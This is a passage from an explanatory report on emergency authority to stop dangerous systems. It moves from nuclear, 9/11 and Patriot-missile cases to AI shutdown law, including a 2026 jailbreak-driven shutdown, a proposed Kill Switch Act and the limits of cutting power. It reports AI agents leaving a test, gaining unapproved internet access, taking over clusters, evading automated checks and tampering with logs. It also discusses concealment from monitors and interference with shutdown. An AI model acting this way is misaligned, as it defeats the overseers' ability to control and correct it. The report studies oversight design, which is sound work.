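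No commander ever used the authority, so nobody knows whether the conditions would have prevented a mistake. Secrecy also kept outsiders from examining them. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and during the 1964 election campaign Johnson denied that any such delegation existed. The first published reference to the instructions appeared in the early 1980s.

### The shoot-down order of September 11, 2001

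On the morning of 11 September 2001, leaders had to delegate the authority to shoot down hijacked airliners while the attack was under way. The 9/11 Commission reconstructed how that authority passed from the White House to the fighter pilots, though some of the times are estimates. NORAD controlled the fighters over Washington through its north-east sector in Rome, New York.

| New York time | What happened |
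|---|---|
| 9:37 | A hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon |
| 9:59 | The White House asked for fighters over Washington |
| 10:03 | A fourth hijacked airliner, United 93, crashed in Pennsylvania after its passengers fought back |
| 10:07 | The north-east sector first heard that United 93 had been hijacked |
| 10:10 | The sector told its pilots over Washington that they had "negative clearance to shoot" |
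| 10:10 to 10:15 | Vice-President Dick Cheney heard that a plane was 80 miles away and authorised fighters to engage it |
| 10:14 to 10:19 | A White House officer repeatedly passed the authorisation to the Pentagon |
| 10:18 | Cheney called President George W. Bush, who confirmed it |
| 10:31 | NORAD's regional command sent the order to the north-east sector in a chat message |
| 10:39 | Cheney told Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, wrongly, that the pilots had the order |
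| 10:42 | Fighters began taking off from Andrews air base under separate orders that left the decision to the lead pilot |

Cheney decided in seconds, which an aide compared to the time a batter takes to decide whether to swing. The order then took 16 to 21 minutes to reach the sector. The sector's commander did not pass it on because he did not understand its implications, and two of his officers were unsure what the pilots should do with it. The pilots' only instruction was to identify an aircraft's type and tail number. Nobody had told them that the threat came from hijacked airliners, and the lead pilot guessed that a Russian cruise missile had hit the Pentagon.

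The plane that Cheney thought was 80 miles away was United 93, which had already crashed. Without the passengers' revolt, it would probably have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23, at least eight minutes before the shootdown order reached the sector. NORAD officials maintained that they would have shot it down. The Commission doubted this, since the sector did not know where the plane was and had no shootdown authority to pass to its pilots.

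Some authority may already have existed below the president, but delegated authority is of little use if the people who hold it do not recognise when it applies. The 9/11 Commission staff paper *Memorandum for the Record* found that NORAD's commander could declare an aircraft hostile and order an attack on it even in peacetime. But the rules appear to have been written with an attack from abroad in mind. At 10:11 the western sector asked which rules applied, and at 10:26 it was still being told that the peacetime rules did. The Commission thought it unlikely that NORAD's commanders would have ordered a shoot-down on their own.

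General David Wherley, who commanded the fighters from Andrews, got his instructions by telephone from a Secret Service agent, who was listening to a colleague at the White House on a second phone. Wherley translated them into an order of "weapons free", which lets the pilot decide whether to shoot. Neither Bush nor Cheney knew about these fighters. Two groups of pilots were therefore flying over the same city, and only the Andrews group had permission to shoot.

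A faster order could also have killed innocent people. At about 10:30 the White House heard that another hijacked plane was five to ten miles away, and Cheney again gave permission to shoot, but the aircraft turned out to be a medical helicopter.

Civil aviation managers did better that morning. According to the 9/11 Commission's *We Have Some Planes*, Ben Sliney, the national operations manager at the air traffic control command centre, learned at 9:42 that a plane had hit the Pentagon and ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. About 4,500 landed without incident. Sliney had no prepared plan for this either, but he could reach every controller directly, and a needless landing would have wasted only money and time. The pilots over Washington were waiting for permission to take an irreversible action, so their superiors were reasonable to be more careful.

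Later that month the Pentagon gave two Air Force generals standing authority to order the shoot-down of an airliner that threatened a US city, as the Indiana Daily Student reported in *Generals now able to down airplanes* (2001). They could use it only as a last resort, when there was no time to consult the president, the defence secretary or other superiors, according to Fox News (2015). This removed most of the steps that had taken up time on 11 September, but pilots would still need to know which plane to attack.

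### Patriot missiles in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a US ground-based air defence system that fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. Its computer classifies the objects its radar detects, and in automatic mode it can fire with little human involvement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three crew members. The first was a British Tornado, which the computer misclassified on 22 March as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The second was a US Navy F/A-18, which the system misclassified as a ballistic missile.

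The crew that shot down the Tornado had a standing rule of self-defence and about a minute to decide. The British inquiry, summarised by the UK Ministry of Defence, found several contributing factors:

- The computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have.
- The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, was not working.
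- The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed.
- The battery was operating on its own.

FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the battery was on its own because it lacked its communications equipment. The crew therefore could not see the wider air picture, which included a second Tornado with a working signal. According to an Australian Army analysis in The Cove, they would have been more likely to overrule the computer if they had had this information. A person took part in the decision but got almost all of their information from the computer.

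US investigators were less critical than the British. They blamed the failed signal and found that the crew had followed their procedures and had not been negligent, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Both inquiries can be right about the crew. If people follow a rule and kill their allies, the rule is probably at fault. The British inquiry is more useful because it examined how the rule was set.

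The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, explained why even a rare error was dangerous. In 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. The 60 batteries could have detected friendly aircraft millions of times. Two wrongful shots in two million detections would be an error rate of one in a million. Yet those two shots made up 18% of the 11 engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls unacceptable.

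The board wanted more operator control, safe return corridors for aircraft and a fix for the identification signal, which had already performed badly in exercises. An army briefing went further and recommended manual operation, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Manual operation suited a war with few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft. Patriot's designers had automated it for heavy missile attacks, in which people might be too slow. All nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 2003 were successes or probable successes, so the automation also did what its designers intended.

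### How sure should a responder be?

Decision theory gives a simple rule for setting a trigger. Let p be the probability that the emergency is real, C the cost of a false trip and L the loss that acting would avert, after subtracting the cost of the action itself. Acting has an expected benefit of pL and an expected cost of (1 − p)C. It is worthwhile if

pL > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C/(C + L)

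If the damage averted by a timely pause (L) is fifty times the loss from a needless one (C), the threshold for pausing is 1/51, or about 2%. An AI laboratory that would lose $20,000 by pausing an evaluation needlessly, and avert $1 million of damage by pausing it in time, should pause at a 2% chance of a real break-in. At that chance, 49 of every 50 pauses would be needless. Managers who adopt the rule have to accept these needless pauses beforehand, or the duty officer will learn from the first few complaints to wait for more certainty.

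The threshold rises quickly as mistakes become more harmful. It is 50% if C equals L and 91% if C is ten times L. This supports the distinction in Eisenhower's instructions between shooting at bombers over the sea and attacking the Soviet Union. Retaliation would also avert much less harm than stopping the bombers, since the first attack would already have happened.

Designers can use the same rule to work out how accurate an alarm needs to be. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) suggest that failing to fire a Patriot could lead to thousands of deaths, and firing at a friendly aircraft to fewer than ten. If the figures are 1,000 and 10, the threshold probability for firing is 10/1,010, about 1%, or odds of 1 to 100. With nine missiles among 41,000 friendly flights, the odds that a target was a missile were about 1 to 4,600 before any classification. To justify firing, the computer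 would have to be at least 46 times as likely to classify a real missile as a missile as to classify a friendly aircraft as one.

The stakes were different in the Tornado case, because an anti-radiation missile threatens the battery rather than a city. If a hit would kill ten soldiers and a mistake would kill two airmen, the threshold for firing is a 2/12, or 17%, probability that the target is a missile. Even if these missiles had been as common as ballistic ones, the classification would have to be more than 900 times as likely for a real missile as for a friendly aircraft to reach that threshold. A self-defence trigger therefore needed much stricter criteria than a city-defence trigger, but the British inquiry found that the criteria were too loose.

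### What the rule leaves out

The formula assumes that the responder must act now or never. Often, though, another minute would bring better evidence, as it probably would have with the Tornado. The responder should then wait if the expected value of the new information is greater than the expected harm from the delay.

Whether standing authority is legal is a separate question from how much harm it is expected to cause. *Authority to order the use of nuclear weapons* describes the president's power to delegate nuclear decisions within the chain of command as almost unlimited. Other countries are stricter about other weapons. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the defence minister to order the shooting down of a hijacked airliner, partly because it violated the human dignity of the innocent people on board. The court would have ruled the same way even if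 shooting down the plane was expected to save more lives on the ground.

Accountability is hard to establish after an incident. On 11 September, Cheney said that he was relying on permission Bush had given him in an earlier call, but the Commission found no document recording that call. A record of Bush's confirmation exists because a deputy suggested calling him again. After the Tornado's loss, investigators cleared the crew, and a minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. An organisation can avoid this gap by naming in advance both the person who approves the trigger and the person who may act on it.

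Delegated authority is also open to abuse, because the person who holds it usually decides whether the conditions for using it are met. Someone who wants to act can exaggerate the danger or make too little effort to reach a superior. Eisenhower's instructions required commanders to make sure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation". Requiring a second person to agree would give stronger protection, but it would take some time. Reviewing every use, including those that turned out well, would also give stronger protection.

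Finally, an adversary can set off the trigger deliberately. The formula takes p as given, but an attacker who knows what counts as evidence can fabricate it. Lay's unidentified submarine could have come from a country that wanted a war between the two superpowers. In a company, an intruder could fake signs of a break-in to make the duty officer disconnect a healthy system, or set off so many alarms that staff stop responding. Keeping the trigger secret helps only until the attacker learns it. Requiring a second sign from an independent source makes deception harder, and allowing only actions that staff can quickly undo limits what the attacker gains from it.

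## Powers and mechanisms for stopping an AI system quickly

An AI laboratory can authorise its own duty officer to pause an evaluation. But to stop a company's AI system, a government needs legal power over the company, and the company needs a way to carry out the order. In June 2026 the United States used export controls to take a commercial AI product off the market, which it had never done before.

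### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. The times below come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and its later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

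| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, night | Amazon warned administration officials |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily |
| 13:00 | They gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 17:21 | Anthropic received the order |
| About 22:00 | Users lost access to Fable |
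| 26 June | The government let some US organisations use Mythos again |
| 30 June | The government lifted the order |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored access |

About a day passed between Amazon's warning and the shutdown, and officials spent most of it on persuasion. Users kept access for more than four and a half hours after the order arrived. The order barred foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using the models, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, realised that complying would mean taking the models offline. He called the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal, so a plainer order might have made the call unnecessary.

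A one-day response is fast for a government, but it would have been too slow for the July 2026 intrusion, in which AI agents gained control of several of Hugging Face's clusters within seven hours.

It took 18 days to get the order lifted and one more to restore general access. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged its first changes inadequate. The company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. It stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

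### The legal basis and the dispute

The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. The Commerce Department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chip technology to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds: a section of a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation on items that might reach foreign military intelligence services.

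Both grounds were doubtful. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. A bill already before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not yet have that power. The government could act within a day partly because no court had to examine these questions first.

Anthropic objected that the letter contained no details of the danger and that the jailbreak was narrow. Every model it later tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. The company also argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report at Anthropic's invitation, agreed that the response was out of proportion. A White House official called the controls "a last resort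 after begging them for hours", according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. The published evidence makes the danger look small, but most of it comes from Anthropic, and the government has not published its own.

The shutdown affected a service that Anthropic says had reached hundreds of millions of people. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes a Californian company whose product depended on Anthropic's models and whose developers included Canadians working from Canada. The company sued the US government on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The UK AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so many users had a weaker substitute.

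### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. But Virtualization Review (2026) points out that the posted draft is dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed anything, so the sponsors had drafted the bill before they could have known of the attack.

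A US bill would require AI companies to be able to shut down their own systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. No US law guarantees that companies can do this, one of the bill's supporters told Roll Call (*AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*).

| Clause | What it provides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The company must be able to stop the model running, end all users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down | Rules due 90 days after enactment |
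| Incident report | The company reports to the department | 15 days after learning of the incident |
| Emergency order | The secretary finds that a covered incident has occurred and orders a proportionate response | None |
| Compliance | The company preserves the model's weights and records, notifies users and confirms that it has carried out the order | As soon as practicable |
| Appeal to the department | The order stays in force meanwhile | Company has 48 hours to appeal; department has 5 days to answer, and silence means refusal |
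| Appeal to a court | A federal appeals court in Washington may review the order | Company has 60 days to file |
| Penalties | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for breaching the emergency clause | After notice and a hearing |

The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but does not need their agreement, so one official can decide, which shortens the convening step. The appeal clauses also favour speed, to the company's disadvantage. If the company appeals at the last moment, a mistaken order can stand for a week before the department has to respond. The order has no expiry date.

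The bill gives companies 15 days to report even the most urgent incident, whereas California allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The bill also sets no maximum time for the shutdown itself, so a company could comply with a switch that takes a day to work, unless the department's rules were stricter.

A covered incident is any of these:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
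- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which includes pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend

None of them counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses.

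### Testing the bill on two real cases

OpenAI's agents broke out during a test, so the exclusion probably covers them. A government lawyer could object that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", which the agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company could argue that its evaluation was still running.

Without the exclusion, the reporting clause might have helped, depending on which warning started the clock.

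| OpenAI staff saw | Report due | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden internet access, about 26 May | About 10 June | The break-in at Hugging Face was still a month away |
| The alert of 27 June | 12 July | The agents had been inside Hugging Face for a day |
| The alert of 19 July | 3 August | The companies had connected the two cases two weeks earlier |

The May sighting would have helped only if the team had recognised it as a reportable incident, which it did not.

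The sponsors have a good reason to exclude tests. Laboratories provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and a duty to report each case would overwhelm the department and might discourage testing. A narrower exclusion could cover only behaviour that stays inside the test environment. An agent that reached the open internet would then count, even if this happened during a test.

The coverage rules create another gap. They apply to systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, run by companies that offer such technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The unreleased research model that did most of the damage in July had no customers or revenue. If "such technology" means all of a company's large models, OpenAI would probably qualify anyway. If it means the particular model, even a popular new release would be exempt for its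 first calendar year. The department could settle this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

The secretary must also find that an incident "has occurred", and a credible risk is not enough. An agent that merely pursues an unintended goal already meets the definition, so this requirement is less restrictive than it might seem. But a jailbreak that researchers report before anyone misuses it is not a covered incident, so the bill would probably not have authorised the shutdown of Fable 5 in June.

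*Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. President Trump has threatened to veto Democratic bills, but *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes AI as one of the few areas with support from both parties.

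### Convincing a court first

In October 2026, Politico published a different bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite a part that overrides some state laws, but it did not promise to change the court requirement.

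The Kill Switch Act lets the government act first and justify its action later, while Anthropic's draft requires the justification first. A judge would probably have refused the June shutdown, since by Anthropic's account the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic was the target of that shutdown, so it has an interest in the draft's rule, but other companies and their customers would gain the same protection.

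Getting a court order first takes time and requires a high standard of proof. When a pause would cause little disruption and the possible harm is large, the trigger rule for responders justifies a pause even if the probability of harm is only a few per cent, which no court would call an imminent catastrophe. The court's standard suits a permanent ban much better than a two-day pause. To combine speed with judicial review, Congress could let an order take effect at once and lapse after, say, 72 hours unless a judge extends it.

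Neither procedure would have ended the July intrusion in time. Until 20 July, nobody had connected the attack to OpenAI, so officials would not have known which company to send an order to or take to court. By then, the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week.

### Why officials cannot simply cut the power

If a company will not or cannot stop its AI system, one option is to cut off the electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do this both quickly and legally. The report places it last on a ladder of six responses because it is the least precise and the most costly.

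| Response | Who acts | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company using the model | Nobody notices the problem |
| 2. Disconnect the system and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | Nobody has a full list of the credentials |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines it does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or does not answer, and a court order takes time |
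| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, and the data centre's landlord | Many private companies must act, under untested or unsuitable laws |
| 6. Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power, or computers in another country |

Colgan and colleagues consider a case more moderate than a civilisational emergency, in which officials might disregard the legal obstacles. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space at a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments. The model's developer has no control over the adapted version.

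Officials would first have to find the building where the system was running. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so it can be done at many smaller and less visible sites. If the firm did not cooperate, officials' realistic option would be to seek a court order. Even then, batteries and generators might keep the computers running for hours after grid power was cut, as they did when data centres in northern Virginia disconnected from the grid in July 2024 and again in July 2026.

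The finding concerns current US law. The case unfolds over weeks, so a court order that took two days would still prevent later break-ins. Slow legal procedure is therefore a smaller problem here than not knowing where the agent is. Colgan and colleagues add that shutting down a system is unlikely to work if it can restart elsewhere faster than officials can find it.

They also criticise current proposals for settling who may decide to stop a system while neglecting how to carry out the decision. For example, the mid-sized firm would probably earn too little for the proposed Kill Switch Act to cover it, and the developer would have no switch for a version it does not run.

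### Accident or adversary?

Gruetzemacher's framework reserves automatic circuit breakers for accidental loss of control and uses deliberate escalation against a system that resists. An accidental spiral ends once the systems driving it are separated, but an adversarial system keeps looking for a way out, so each restriction must stay in place until people verify that the threat is gone.

Gruetzemacher also sorts responses by severity. The mildest affect only a single data centre. The next class restricts networks or groups of data centres, and the most severe shuts down critical infrastructure such as power, possibly harming billions of people. Automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for that last class because a false trip would itself be a catastrophe. Governments could build the milder circuit breakers now with little political difficulty, but plans for escalation need national-security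 authorisation.

The division is useful only if responders can tell which kind of incident they face, but Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside the framework. The July 2026 incident had features of both kinds. Hundreds of agents that were supposed to work separately began to cooperate, which the framework lists as a form of accidental loss of control. They also evaded automated checks and tampered with logs, as an adversary would. On 26 August, more than five weeks after the 19 July alert, the investigators published their explanation of what the agents were trying to do, which was too late to help responders choose a procedure.

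Responders may not need to classify an incident before they act. In both kinds of incident, a sensible first step is to pause the system and cut its connections within one facility, which a machine can do without knowing the cause. The classification matters when someone wants to restart the system. A stock exchange can let a halt expire after 15 minutes because the danger usually fades while trading is stopped. If an AI pause expired the same way, an adversarial system could resume what it was doing.

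OpenAI made roughly this mistake in early July, when it rebuilt its package server and resumed the evaluations with the same models. In Gruetzemacher's terms, it had contained the incident without neutralising the threat. Under a safer rule, laboratories would treat every unexplained case as adversarial until someone shows otherwise, and would first restart the system in a restricted mode for diagnosis. They would lose working time to harmless faults, but they could still apply the initial pause automatically.

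Gruetzemacher allows automatic breakers against an adversary in extreme cases, where people may have lost the ability to respond. A breaker should also fail safe, so that damage to it disconnects the system.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded each case, following rules that Perez had fixed in advance. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases he retained.

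Among incidents that could have been stopped, those involving deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores usually had somebody with a practical way to intervene but nobody with clear authority to do so. In those involving vehicles, robots and AI agents, the technical ability to stop the system was usually missing. A law like the Kill Switch Act, which requires companies to build that ability, addresses this problem better than the lack of clear authority.

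Stops became more common as systems became more autonomous because people can still stop a moving robot, while a deepfake may have done most of its harm by the time anybody reports it. For the same reason, the 80% figure does not mean that four in five harms were preventable. The database also contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, and two language models can make the same mistake.

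Perez then surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contained binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when the system may resume. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but does not specify who may order a suspension and on what evidence.

A stop button works only if somebody presses it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts railway station, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. Pressing the button required no permission or expertise, and the danger was in plain view. None of these conditions holds in an AI incident, which strengthens the case for triggers that do not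 depend on a bystander.

### What should trip the switch?

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers want kill switches without making clear who would use them, what they would turn off and when. Deciding when to use them is the hardest of these to automate, because AI has no universally accepted measure to monitor, as stock markets have with share prices.

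In the June dispute, Anthropic and the government had the same report but disagreed about how serious it was. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they extend an attacker's abilities beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work an attack still takes, and how easily others could find the technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on the first criterion.

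Such a score would give officials and companies a shared scale. It depends on experts' judgement, so it could speed up a committee's decision but could not trigger a halt by itself. Automatic triggers need simpler events that a computer can check in seconds, such as an agent gaining unapproved internet access or a system continuing to run after an instruction to stop. These events cover only part of the danger.

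### Copies beyond the operator's reach

A shutdown order can stop only the copies that the company runs. Under the Kill Switch Act, the department must consider how companies make their models' weights available, but a company cannot switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded. A US order also would not bind an operator in another country.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis list what a wider halt would need. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours halting dangerous AI development. They judge that governments could already track shipments of AI chips, inspect data centres and impose controls there. There are not yet even working prototypes of chips that enforce rules themselves or models that run only on particular hardware. Most of the plans they examine depend on at least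 some of these immature methods.

Barnett and colleagues conclude that limiting the spread of weights is essential to most plans, because control may be impossible once they have spread. This is a reason to decide on safeguards before a release. An off switch can still be useful for the strongest models, which tend to run on servers their developers own or rent. For copies elsewhere, defenders have to rely on patching software and monitoring their own networks, as they did against Slammer.

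### Services that stop with the model

Shutting down a model that many services use may do more harm than letting it run. Perez compares some shutdowns to those of chemical plants, where an abrupt stop can cause the chemical release that operators want to prevent. A fail-safe rule that disconnects a model whenever its monitor breaks would be reasonable for a benchmark test but dangerous for a hospital that had no alternative to it.

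Under the Kill Switch Act, the department must consider requiring companies to be able to take graduated measures: slowing a model, limiting access, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The department must also weigh the risk to critical infrastructure.

Slowing a model can give people time to decide. If an incident needs a fixed number of actions, cutting the rate to a tenth makes it last ten times as long. The agents at Hugging Face took 3 hours 46 minutes to go from their first command on a production server to full control of the underlying machine. At a tenth of the speed, they would have needed about 38 hours, enough for a committee to meet, assuming that their rate of action was what limited them. Throttling would not help against a single harmful act such as the false police tip, and it would slow legitimate users by the same factor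 unless the company could limit it to suspicious accounts.

Fallbacks already work on a small scale. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, an older Anthropic model answers it. Moving every customer at once is harder, because the older model needs enough computing capacity and has to handle tasks that customers designed for the newer one. Companies can find out whether it will cope only by rehearsing the switch. They should also check that the backup does not share the fault that made them stop the first model.

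### Abuse of the power

A government that can switch off a company's main product can also use that power to punish the company. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Just Security reports speculation that the government singled Anthropic out again in June. An official told Axios that other models did not reach Mythos's level of danger. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without seeing the letter or the evidence.

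The threat of another shutdown order can change what companies do even if the government never issues one. One person familiar with the June events called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". Perez recounts that later that month OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest. After Anthropic's models came back online, the company promised to give the government earlier access to future ones. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the possibility of another shutdown could weigh on the company's plans to sell shares to the public. Earlier testing may well make releases safer, but companies agreed to it under pressure from a government power that no court had reviewed.

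The Kill Switch Act would be an improvement in some respects, because it names the official who decides, limits orders to defined incidents, and requires a proportionate response and a report to Congress. Its checks are still weak when they matter most, since all three officials involved serve the same president and the department hears the first appeal against its own order. Publishing the reasons for an order within a few days, with sensitive details removed, would let outsiders compare how the government treats different companies. An expiry date for each order would help more, because officials would have to justify keeping a system off instead of leaving the company to prove that it should come back on.
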